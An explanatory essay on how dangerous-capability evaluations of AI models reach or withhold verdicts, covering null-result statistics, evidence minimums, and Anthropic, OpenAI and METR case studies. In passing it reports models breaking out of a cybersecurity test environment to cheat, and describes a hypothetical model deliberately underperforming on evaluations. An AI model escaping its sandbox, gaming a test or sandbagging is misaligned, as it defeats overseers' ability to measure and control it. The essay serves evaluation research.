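# When a safety evaluator should decline to issue a verdict on an AI model

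## What an evaluator decides and how the decision can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or attacking computer networks without human guidance. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation, also run them. Whoever asks for the test normally wants a verdict from the evaluator, which is a statement that the capability is either present or absent at a level that matters.

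An evaluator decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers have published safety frameworks that set these thresholds in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, explains that a model that reaches a threshold poses an intolerable risk unless it has sufficient safeguards. The verdict therefore affects whether the model needs those safeguards, but sometimes the test results don't support either a yes or a no.

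### From threat model to verdict

An evaluator starts with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause the harm, what steps they would take, and what stops them today. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures this as a ladder whose rungs include money, materials, and trained staff. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same AI model can therefore be dangerous when one actor uses it and nearly useless to another, so the threat model has to name the actor.

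The evaluator next needs a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. In its September 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, is the ability to stand in for the rare expert talent needed to develop a novel weapon. Both thresholds are written in words, so someone has to turn them into something measurable.

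Evaluators cannot have a model build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a proxy task as one that a model must be able to do if it can carry out the harmful plan. Good proxies are hard to find. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports that AI made no significant difference to completing a multistage procedure in a real laboratory, in a trial with 153 participants using models from mid-2025. An evaluator who had only one of these results would lean towards "present" if it was the first and "absent" if it was the second.

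The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will fail a biology test however much it knows, so some developers keep versions with fewer refusals for testing. Scores also depend on the tools, prompts and amount of computation the model is given. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, varied the number of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, that each attempt could use. Raising the limit from one million to ten million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, though the gain varied a lot between models. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the maximum of 50 million tokens. On a medical benchmark, the extra tokens made almost no difference, so a low score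 does not always mean that the model would do much better with a higher limit.

Still, *Frontier Lag* (2026) seems right that a capability claim that doesn't explain how the model was elicited is a claim about a testing configuration. Elicitation can fall short in basic ways. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations lacked standard techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

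The last steps are scoring and the verdict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version, which maps each threshold to a score on a suite of tasks and argues from a lower score that misuse is implausible. The mapping is probably the weakest step in the procedure. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum says developers may use human expert performance as the threshold. If a novice using the model still performs well below that level on key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that an obstacle to the harm remains. This approach assumes that novices who fall significantly short of expert level do not pose enough risk to matter.

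### Measurement, verdict and release decision

Public discussion tends to conflate the measurement, the verdict and the release decision. The measurement is the number of attempts and successes in the test, with a particular set of tools and a particular budget. The verdict is a claim about the model, which the measurement may or may not support. The release decision follows the verdict and also depends on factors the capability test leaves out, such as how strong the safeguards are and who will get access.

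Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 separates the measurement, the verdict and the decision. The measurement was that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and shared several of its weaknesses. The verdict was yes for CB-1 and no for CB-2. The decision was to release the model with the expanded biological safeguards that earlier models already had. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty", a qualification that a verdict of "absent" alone would have left out.

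A developer can also decide without a verdict. In a post explaining a rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. It applied the safeguards anyway, a precautionary default of treating as present any risk it could not rule out. This decided what Anthropic would do with its own models while leaving the verdict open, and Anthropic reports that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

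How much evidence is enough depends on which of these it has to support. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), in *The Illusion of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that once provides usable help with a chemical weapon. One verified instance may be enough to justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it would happen again. Choosing the safer of two configurations requires matched measurements of both. They work at Microsoft and write about finished products rather than bare models, but the point applies to bare models too. It is also a reason to have different people run the assessment and make the go/no-go decision, as the Frontier Model Forum says some developers do.

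### Why presence and absence are not symmetrical

One verified success shows that a model can do a task. Failures don't prove that it can't, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, a larger budget or the right tools.

Clymer and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before an evaluator can conclude that a model cannot cause a harm because it failed the proxy tasks. The ability to do the proxy tasks must be necessary for causing the harm. Fine-tuning (further training on the tasks) must reliably bring out the ability if the model has it. The model must stay incapable while people use and modify it. The testers must be about as good at finding dangerous uses as the people who will later look for them. Shah and colleagues concede that Google DeepMind's own method has trouble with the last condition, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. A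 verdict that the ability is absent, unlike a verdict that it is present, can also become wrong after release, because outsiders keep finding better prompts and tools for the model.

In practice, verdicts that a capability is absent still rely heavily on a model's failures. MCNAIR, which independently assessed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that most of Anthropic's case on CB-2 depends on models failing in red-teaming, exercises in which people try to get dangerous help out of a model. An expert who watches a model give bad strategic advice learns more than a score of zero would show, but has only seen the model fail with those testers and those methods.

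A verdict that a capability is present can also be wrong. The success it rests on may be spurious. CSIS recounts that during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Their test score would have been worthless as evidence of the capability, although the break-in itself was fairly convincing evidence of it. A genuine success can also fall short of the threshold. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that one success under favourable conditions shows that something is feasible but may reveal little about a typical attempt. One success is therefore not enough to meet a threshold that requires reliable help.

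### Twenty failed attempts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 20 independent attempts at breaking into a test server, and all 20 fail. This is a null result, meaning a test that produced no successes. The evaluator then has to work out what the result shows about the model.

An evaluator who sees 20 failures in 20 trials can report an upper confidence bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence level. A model that succeeds at a rate p fails 20 times in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p of about 13.9%. So at 95% confidence the evaluator can rule out only success rates above roughly one in seven. Someone who could try 50 times with a model that succeeds one time in seven would almost certainly succeed at least once. Concluding from the 20 failures that the model cannot do the task could therefore be badly wrong.

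The bound also holds only for the set-up that produced it. Two thousand failures with a bad prompt would give a very tight bound on what the model does with that prompt, but not on what it does with a better one.

The other answer is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. To calculate the ratio, the evaluator needs to know how often a capable model would succeed on this particular test. If it would succeed on one attempt in ten, it would fail all 20 attempts 12% of the time. A model without the capability would always fail, so the ratio is 0.12. The evaluator then multiplies the ratio by the prior odds, which are the odds that the capability is present before counting this result, to get the new odds. Even prior odds become 0.12 to 1, or an 11% probability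 that the capability is present.

Everything turns on the two inputs, as the same 20 failures show under other assumptions:

| How often a capable model succeeds per attempt | Chance that it fails all 20 | Probability of presence, from even prior odds | Probability of presence, from prior odds of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% | 33% |
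| 1% | 82% | 45% | 77% |

In the top row, the null result nearly settles whether the model has the capability, but in the bottom row it barely changes anyone's view. An evaluator can estimate which row applies by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the test detects the capability in them. Without that figure, a reader cannot judge how much weight to give a null result.

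Kaur also quantifies the asymmetry. For the claim that a model is capable under some elicitation, a null result has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however many trials are run. A reproduced success has a ratio of one over the test's false-positive rate, so 100 if the test wrongly reports success one time in a hundred. The figure of 100 seems too high, because it assumes that a capable model would nearly always produce the success, and in that case a null result would be strong evidence too. If a capable model produced it one time in ten, the ratio would be 10. A success is still stronger evidence than a null result, and evaluators can lower the false-positive rate by running the exploit again, but they cannot show that a model is incapable by re-checking a failure.

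For questions of frequency, the asymmetry can vanish. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful output on 1% of prompts with one that does so on 0.5%. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful output favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even one harmful output favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would have produced around five. But a person who wants a weapon can keep trying, so a capability threshold usually depends more on whether the model can do something at all than on how often it does.

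### False clearance and false alarm

An evaluator issues a false clearance by declaring a capability absent when the model has it, and raises a false alarm by declaring one present when the model lacks it.

Weak elicitation, too few attempts and a badly chosen proxy all lead to false clearances. The model itself might also cause one. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model whose hacking ability is a "very high risk" but which evaluators rate "medium risk" because it underperforms on purpose. To do this, the model needs some evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. False alarms occur when test questions leak into training data, or when developers train on tasks so similar to the test that, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, a model can excel at it without acquiring the underlying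 ability.

The Frontier Model Forum holds that missing a harmful capability is worse than doing extra testing, which is hard to dispute for catastrophic harms. But a false alarm can do more harm than extra testing would. It can delay a useful model or keep one from network defenders, whom CSIS wants to have access before attackers do. For any given test, an evaluator who sets a stricter threshold for declaring a capability absent will issue fewer false clearances but raise more false alarms, and reducing both requires better evidence.

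Proposals differ over what an evaluator should do when that better evidence is missing. One is to answer yes or no anyway, on the ground that somebody has to act and a precautionary default can cover doubtful cases. Another is to set a minimum standard of evidence before testing and issue no verdict if it isn't met. A third is sequential testing, in which the evaluator decides after each trial whether to stop with a verdict or continue. An evaluator with few results could also use results from earlier models and related tests, by moving a noisy estimate towards the average of similar cases. Palia and colleagues would let evaluators record "insufficient evidence" as an outcome, much as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) asks reviewers of content moderation to separate "no finding" from "uninformative". The last proposal is that experts judge all the evidence together when a test fails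 to settle the question.

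## The case for always answering yes or no

A developer with a finished model must either release it or hold it back, even if the evaluator declines to say whether it has a dangerous capability. The effect of declining depends on the release rule. If the rule requires safeguards only after a verdict of "present", declining has the same effect as answering "absent". If the rule allows release only after a verdict of "absent", declining has the same effect as answering "present". An evaluator who declines therefore still affects the decision, but leaves the consequences to someone who knows the tests less well.

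A firm answer also makes it harder for a developer to back out when safeguards prove expensive. Anthropic built its first scaling policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards once a model exceeded a certain capability level. It hoped this would make its staff treat the safeguards as launch requirements. Allowing a third answer, that the evidence is insufficient, would weaken that pressure, since a developer who expects a finding that the capability is present has a reason to choose it.

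The obvious objection is that the evaluator may not know the answer. The precautionary default is meant to deal with this. Under this default, every test leads to a yes or no, and doubt produces false alarms rather than false clearances.

### Testing as a rule of behaviour

This way of thinking goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Egon Pearson looked for rules of behaviour that would ensure that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", having given up on using a test to learn whether a particular hypothesis is true. Neyman later wrote that accepting a hypothesis means deciding to take one action rather than another, without necessarily believing the hypothesis.

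An evaluator can apply this by fixing the rule before the test. Suppose again that a capable model would succeed on one attempt in ten, and that the evaluator tolerates a 5% chance of false clearance. The rule is to answer "absent" only if the model fails all n attempts. A capable model fails them all with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 29. With only 20 attempts the probability would be 12%, so an evaluator who had to stop there would answer "present" even if the model failed all 20.

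The drawback of this rule is false alarms. If the grading wrongly records a success one time in a hundred, a model without the capability has a 25% chance of at least one recorded success in 29 attempts, which would trigger a false alarm. The evaluator can work out both error rates in advance, without estimating how likely it is that this particular model is dangerous.

Ronald Fisher, Neyman's long-time opponent, objected that such rules suit a factory accepting or rejecting batches of goods much better than they suit science. Frontier models also differ from batches of goods, because evaluators test only a few, each different from the last, and one false clearance could be disastrous. A low long-run error rate is therefore limited reassurance. The calculation also depends on the guess that a capable model succeeds one time in ten. In their early work, Neyman and Pearson themselves allowed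 a statistician to remain in doubt instead of choosing one of two answers.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic applied the precautionary default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and its previous model ran under ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It reached the ASL-4 threshold if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme.

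In the system card for the two models, Anthropic distinguishes tests that rule a capability out from tests that rule it in. On a rule-out test, a low enough score clears the model. A rule-in test requires reliable success and usually involves a trial with human participants, so it is much harder to run. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests.

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. The control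 group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times.

Opus 4 was therefore below the lower cut-off, and applying the cut-off mechanically would have cleared it on this test. Anthropic judged the result too close to the cut-off to clear the model, which seems right given how small the groups were. Each group's average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and combining the two as independent errors gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 4.4 times for the uplift. The trial also had almost no chance of producing a firm verdict of "present". With the control group averaging 25%, even perfect scores for everyone who used the model would have been an uplift of 4 times, which is below the upper cut-off.

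The other ASL-3 tests with numerical or pass-fail cut-offs gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
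| Designing DNA that evades screening | a viable design that evades several screening methods | not met | not met |
| Laboratory benchmark, four parts | human level on all four | three of four | not met |

Some of these results were weak evidence. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on the image questions, so that test could no longer rule out risk from a new model. Anthropic considered the grading of the knowledge questions unreliable. Deloitte's red-teamers spent three days with the models and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some of the steps toward a weapon. They also saw it make critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

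Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could not rule it out, and released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although the model scored in the middle band on both virology tasks and Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation of scores in that band. The rest of the evidence favoured clearing Sonnet 4: its uplift was 1.70 times, and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. But the cut-offs didn't specify how much doubt was enough to trigger the default, so someone at Anthropic had to decide.

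Anthropic was confident that neither model reached ASL-4, but it had thinner evidence for this. One expert spent two days testing whether the models could help specialists develop a new weapon, and found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.41 for Sonnet 3.7, but the test had no pass mark and Anthropic treated it only as weak evidence. On four of six computational biology tasks, every model fell clearly below the level that would raise concern. Most of this evidence shows that Opus 4 was not much more capable than Sonnet 3.7, which is reassuring only if Sonnet 3.7 was itself well below the threshold. Anthropic believed it was, and may well have been right. But the company had left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined, so if it had been unable to rule out ASL-4, it would have had no finished set of safeguards to apply.

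Anthropic did have a precaution available for ASL-3. It added classifiers that screen what users send and what the model writes, tightened security around the model, and set up a programme that pays outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards. The safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic re-ran its biology-related test prompts. The precaution may have proved useful later. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported bioweapons development, though that doesn't show that the users would have succeeded.

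The default also protects nobody when the safeguards are off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic was officially treating the capability as present during those eleven months, but the contractors had access without the main safeguard.

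OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help, and called its approach precautionary. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, always-on monitors, and action against accounts that broke the rules.

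Anthropic left the question of capability open and applied the safeguards provisionally, while OpenAI put the model in the High category and explained its doubt. Users would notice little difference, but someone using the public record to learn what models could do in mid-2025 might, because a list of the models OpenAI treats as High would mix those that have shown the capability with those for which nobody could rule it out.

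Both decisions show that the precautionary default can work, but they are weaker support for always giving a verdict, because each company made a yes-or-no decision about safeguards without establishing whether its model had the capability. Neyman could reply that a verdict only serves to settle what action to take. That is fair if only the developer uses the verdict, but governments and other developers use it too, and Anthropic found that doubt about a capability makes a weak case for asking them to act.

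### When the safeguards cost more

How well the default works depends on the cost of the safeguards. Let p be the probability that the capability is present, H the harm the safeguards would prevent if it is, and C their cost. Applying them is worthwhile on average when p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C/H.

If the burden of the safeguards is 1% of the harm they would prevent, the developer should apply them whenever the probability of that harm is above 1%. An evaluator who can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 60% has still given the developer enough information to decide. But if the next level of safeguards would keep the model off the market, at a burden equal to 40% of the harm, the developer should release the model at 10% and withhold it at 60%, so the decision depends on which figure is right. The developer can still follow the default, but it may give up a useful model over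 a false alarm.

Anthropic described something like this problem in its February 2026 account of why it rewrote the policy. ASL-3 had proved feasible at reasonable cost, it said, but the safeguards it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". If safeguards like these were required, a developer that merely couldn't rule out the capability might have to stop.

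### From fixed levels to argued cases

Anthropic had begun moving away from fixed tests by October 2024. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company that month replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement for an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, which kept the burden of proof on whoever wanted to clear the model. Anthropic also dropped a fixed safety buffer between tested models and the threshold, reasoning that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

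Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, the February 2026 rewrite, went further. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations no longer attach a fixed list of controls to each future level. Instead, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make a "strong argument" that the model will not cause catastrophic harm. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3.

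Anthropic's main reason for dropping the old structure is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic also blames the ambiguity of its thresholds and a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have kept the old structure by writing ASL-4 and ASL-5 requirements that were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

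The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the levels were mainly meant to bind Anthropic, so that it would have to keep a difficult promise or admit breaking it. A company that judges its own arguments can always convince itself if the release matters enough. This seems the most serious objection to the new policy, and Anthropic partly concedes it. In the policy, Anthropic warns that developers may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment and says it would ultimately prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

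Holden Karnofsky, who defended the change in a personal post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The changelog supports the first point. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. If Karnofsky is right, the old thresholds bound the company less than they appeared to, and one of the main arguments for yes-or-no answers was weaker all along, because a firm verdict does not constrain a developer that can rewrite the threshold.

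### METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

The new policy still contains yes-or-no questions, and one was soon in doubt. It concerns automated R&D, the point at which AI takes over or dramatically speeds up AI researchers' work. In February Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year, then revised the wording in April and again on 8 July.

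Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one, so if an ordinary year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a doubled year brings an 81-fold increase. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

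Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report. It covers models as of 15 July, a week after the threshold's final revision. The revision has a sensible rationale, since the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway acceleration, but Anthropic was still judging its models against a threshold it had just changed.

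Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that AI had significantly sped up its research but not yet doubled its pace. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk "low", but with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

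METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed the equivalent section of the February report. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) wrote on its page for the review that it expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly. So outside reviewers can provide some check on an argued case, though in that instance they did so after Anthropic had published it.

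METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, but readers can check only part of its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

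*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR's baseline differs slightly from the one in Anthropic's policy, but a threshold of doubling falls well inside that range. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

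Answering only "absent" would have hidden this doubt, and answering only "present" might have suggested more danger than METR found. A defender of yes-or-no answers could say that an early-warning threshold is meant to trigger early, so a plausible crossing should count as a crossing. This follows from the precautionary default, and it seems a reasonable policy for an early warning.

Under Anthropic's current policy, a model counts as "highly capable" only if the company concludes that it has crossed the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic would then have to get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report. If it also had a clear lead over competitors, it would have to delay development and deployment until it could strongly argue that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, but a plausible crossing triggers neither obligation under this policy.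 Under the October 2024 rule, a plausible crossing would have made it hard to argue that the models were sufficiently far from the threshold.

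## The case for a minimum amount of evidence fixed in advance

Anthropic had to decide after its tests how much doubt about Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was too much. An evaluator can settle this before testing by setting an evidence minimum, the amount of evidence below which it will not issue a verdict. For a verdict of "absent", the test must be large enough that it would probably have found the capability if the model had it.

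Without a minimum amount of evidence, a developer who wants a clean result does best by testing very little, because ten attempts are more likely than a thousand to turn up nothing, whatever the model can do.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, test for absence with a one-sided hypothesis test. Someone names a success rate too high to tolerate, and the evaluator runs independent trials. The evaluator may declare the capability absent only if a model at or above that rate would have been unlikely to succeed so rarely. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, applies the same idea to AI systems in use. A claim that failures are rare enough counts as supported only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is at or below a tolerable rate chosen before the test. If the bound is higher, the claim is "Unresolved", which Srivastava warns does not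 mean safe.

### How many clean trials are enough

For a model that succeeds one time in ten, 29 straight failures bring the chance of a false clearance below 5%. At any success rate p, the chance after n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top is about −3 and, for small p, the bottom is about −p, so the evaluator needs about 3/p trials. Equivalently, n failures in a row rule out success rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

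By the exact formula, it takes 299 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Running thousands of short prompts is practical, but nobody is going to run 2,995 uplift trials that take two days each.

The Clopper-Pearson bound works for any test result, including those with successes, which the rule of three doesn't cover. If the model succeeds k times in n trials, the upper bound is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would happen 5% of the time. With no successes, this is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which gives the earlier figure of 13.9% for 20 failures, compared with 15% from the rule of three. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version that splits the allowed error between an upper and a lower bound. At 95% confidence, that version needs 368 trials with no successes to rule out a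 rate of 1%, so an evaluator should state which version the minimum is based on.

Suppose the tolerable rate is 1% and the evaluator has run 299 trials. With no successes, the evaluator can declare the capability absent at that rate. Seven or more successes support a verdict of "present", and one to six support neither verdict. (If the threshold is whether the model can do the task at all, one verified success is enough for "present".) An evaluator who wants to be able to clear a model despite one success has to plan for 473 trials. The evaluator also has to fix the number of trials before seeing any results, because stopping early or adding trials after an unwanted success requires a sequential test, which uses different mathematics.

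A minimum of 299 trials protects well against false clearance, but it can also keep harmless models from being cleared. Over 299 trials, a 1% rate of grading errors has a 95% chance of producing at least one false success, so evaluators need to re-run every success. They also need more trials if the model's true success rate is above zero but acceptable. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would have no successes in 299 trials only 22% of the time. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 successes allowed, it would pass about 79% of the time, while a model with a true rate of 1% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

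### Setting the minimum from costs and prior odds

The 5% is the chance of a clean result if the model's rate is too high. It isn't the chance that the rate is too high after a clean result, which is what a regulator probably wants to know. Kaur gets from one to the other with a likelihood ratio. The comparison is between a rate p, which is too high, and an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction. After n clean trials the ratio is

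Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, which means comparing a rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. After 299 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.22. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, there is an 18% probability that the rate is 1%, even though the test met the 5% standard.

How small the ratio has to be depends on the cost of each error. Let L be the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm, and let O be the prior odds that the rate is too high. Clearing the model is the cheaper choice on average once the odds have fallen to 1/L or lower. The odds after the test are O × Λ, so Λ must be no greater than

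τ = 1/(L·O)

For a regulator who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, L = 100, O = 1 and τ = 0.01. The evaluator needs 915 clean trials to rule out a rate of 1%. After those trials, the odds are 100 to 1 that the model has the acceptable rate rather than the 1% rate.

| Rate to rule out | Clean trials for 5% false clearance | Clean trials for τ = 0.01, compared with half the rate | Clean trials for τ = 0.01, compared with a rate of zero |
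|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The last column seems better suited to many dangerous capabilities. Kaur chose r = 0.5 because safety reports often claim to have halved a harm rate. If the realistic alternative is that the model can't do the task at all, r is zero and the evaluator needs only about half as many trials.

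The prior odds are harder to agree on. If the regulator starts from odds of 4 to 1 that the rate is too high, the minimum rises from 915 trials to 1,190, and at 1 to 9 it falls to 478. At 1 to 100, τ is 1 and the evaluator needs no test. This is correct as decision theory, since someone that confident should already be willing to clear the model, but it means that a developer who is sure its model is harmless could set its own minimum at zero. Someone other than the developer should probably choose L and O and publish them before the test.

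### The evidential ceiling

When p is small, each clean trial multiplies the odds by a number just below 1. For distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, 520 clean trials give a Λ of 0.77, which is very weak evidence. A limited budget therefore limits how far an evaluator can move the odds, and Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling of the test.

If the evaluator can afford at most N independent trials, the lowest rate that a clean result can rule out to the standard τ is approximately

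p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and the regulator's τ of 0.01, the minimum rate is about 1 in 11,000, or about 1 in 70,000 if the regulator only wanted the odds to halve. Below the minimum rate, no clean result within the budget meets the standard, however varied the prompts are. Kaur doesn't say that any particular weapons capability is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates. If one is, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence.

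Evaluators can get around the ceiling by counting a more common event. A model that completes a whole attack one time in 100,000 may complete the first stage far more often, and finding no first-stage completions would then be informative. Kaur makes a similar point about stricter grading, which raises the rate by counting borderline answers as harmful.

Kaur also says the boundary would move if a method required a number of runs that grew more slowly than 1/p as p, the probability of the harm, fell. Two other 2026 papers offer something like this. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' mistakes on easy mathematics problems cluster on a few inputs. On one template about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning where the errors are, sampling there and reweighting the results, Kim, Gu and colleagues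 needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a model fails after safety training by using versions from before and after that training. They reverse the training's change to the model's word probabilities, and keep going until the failure becomes common. They then measure the failure rate at that point and extrapolate back to the safety-trained model. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000 in versions of a small open model, Qwen3-8B. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

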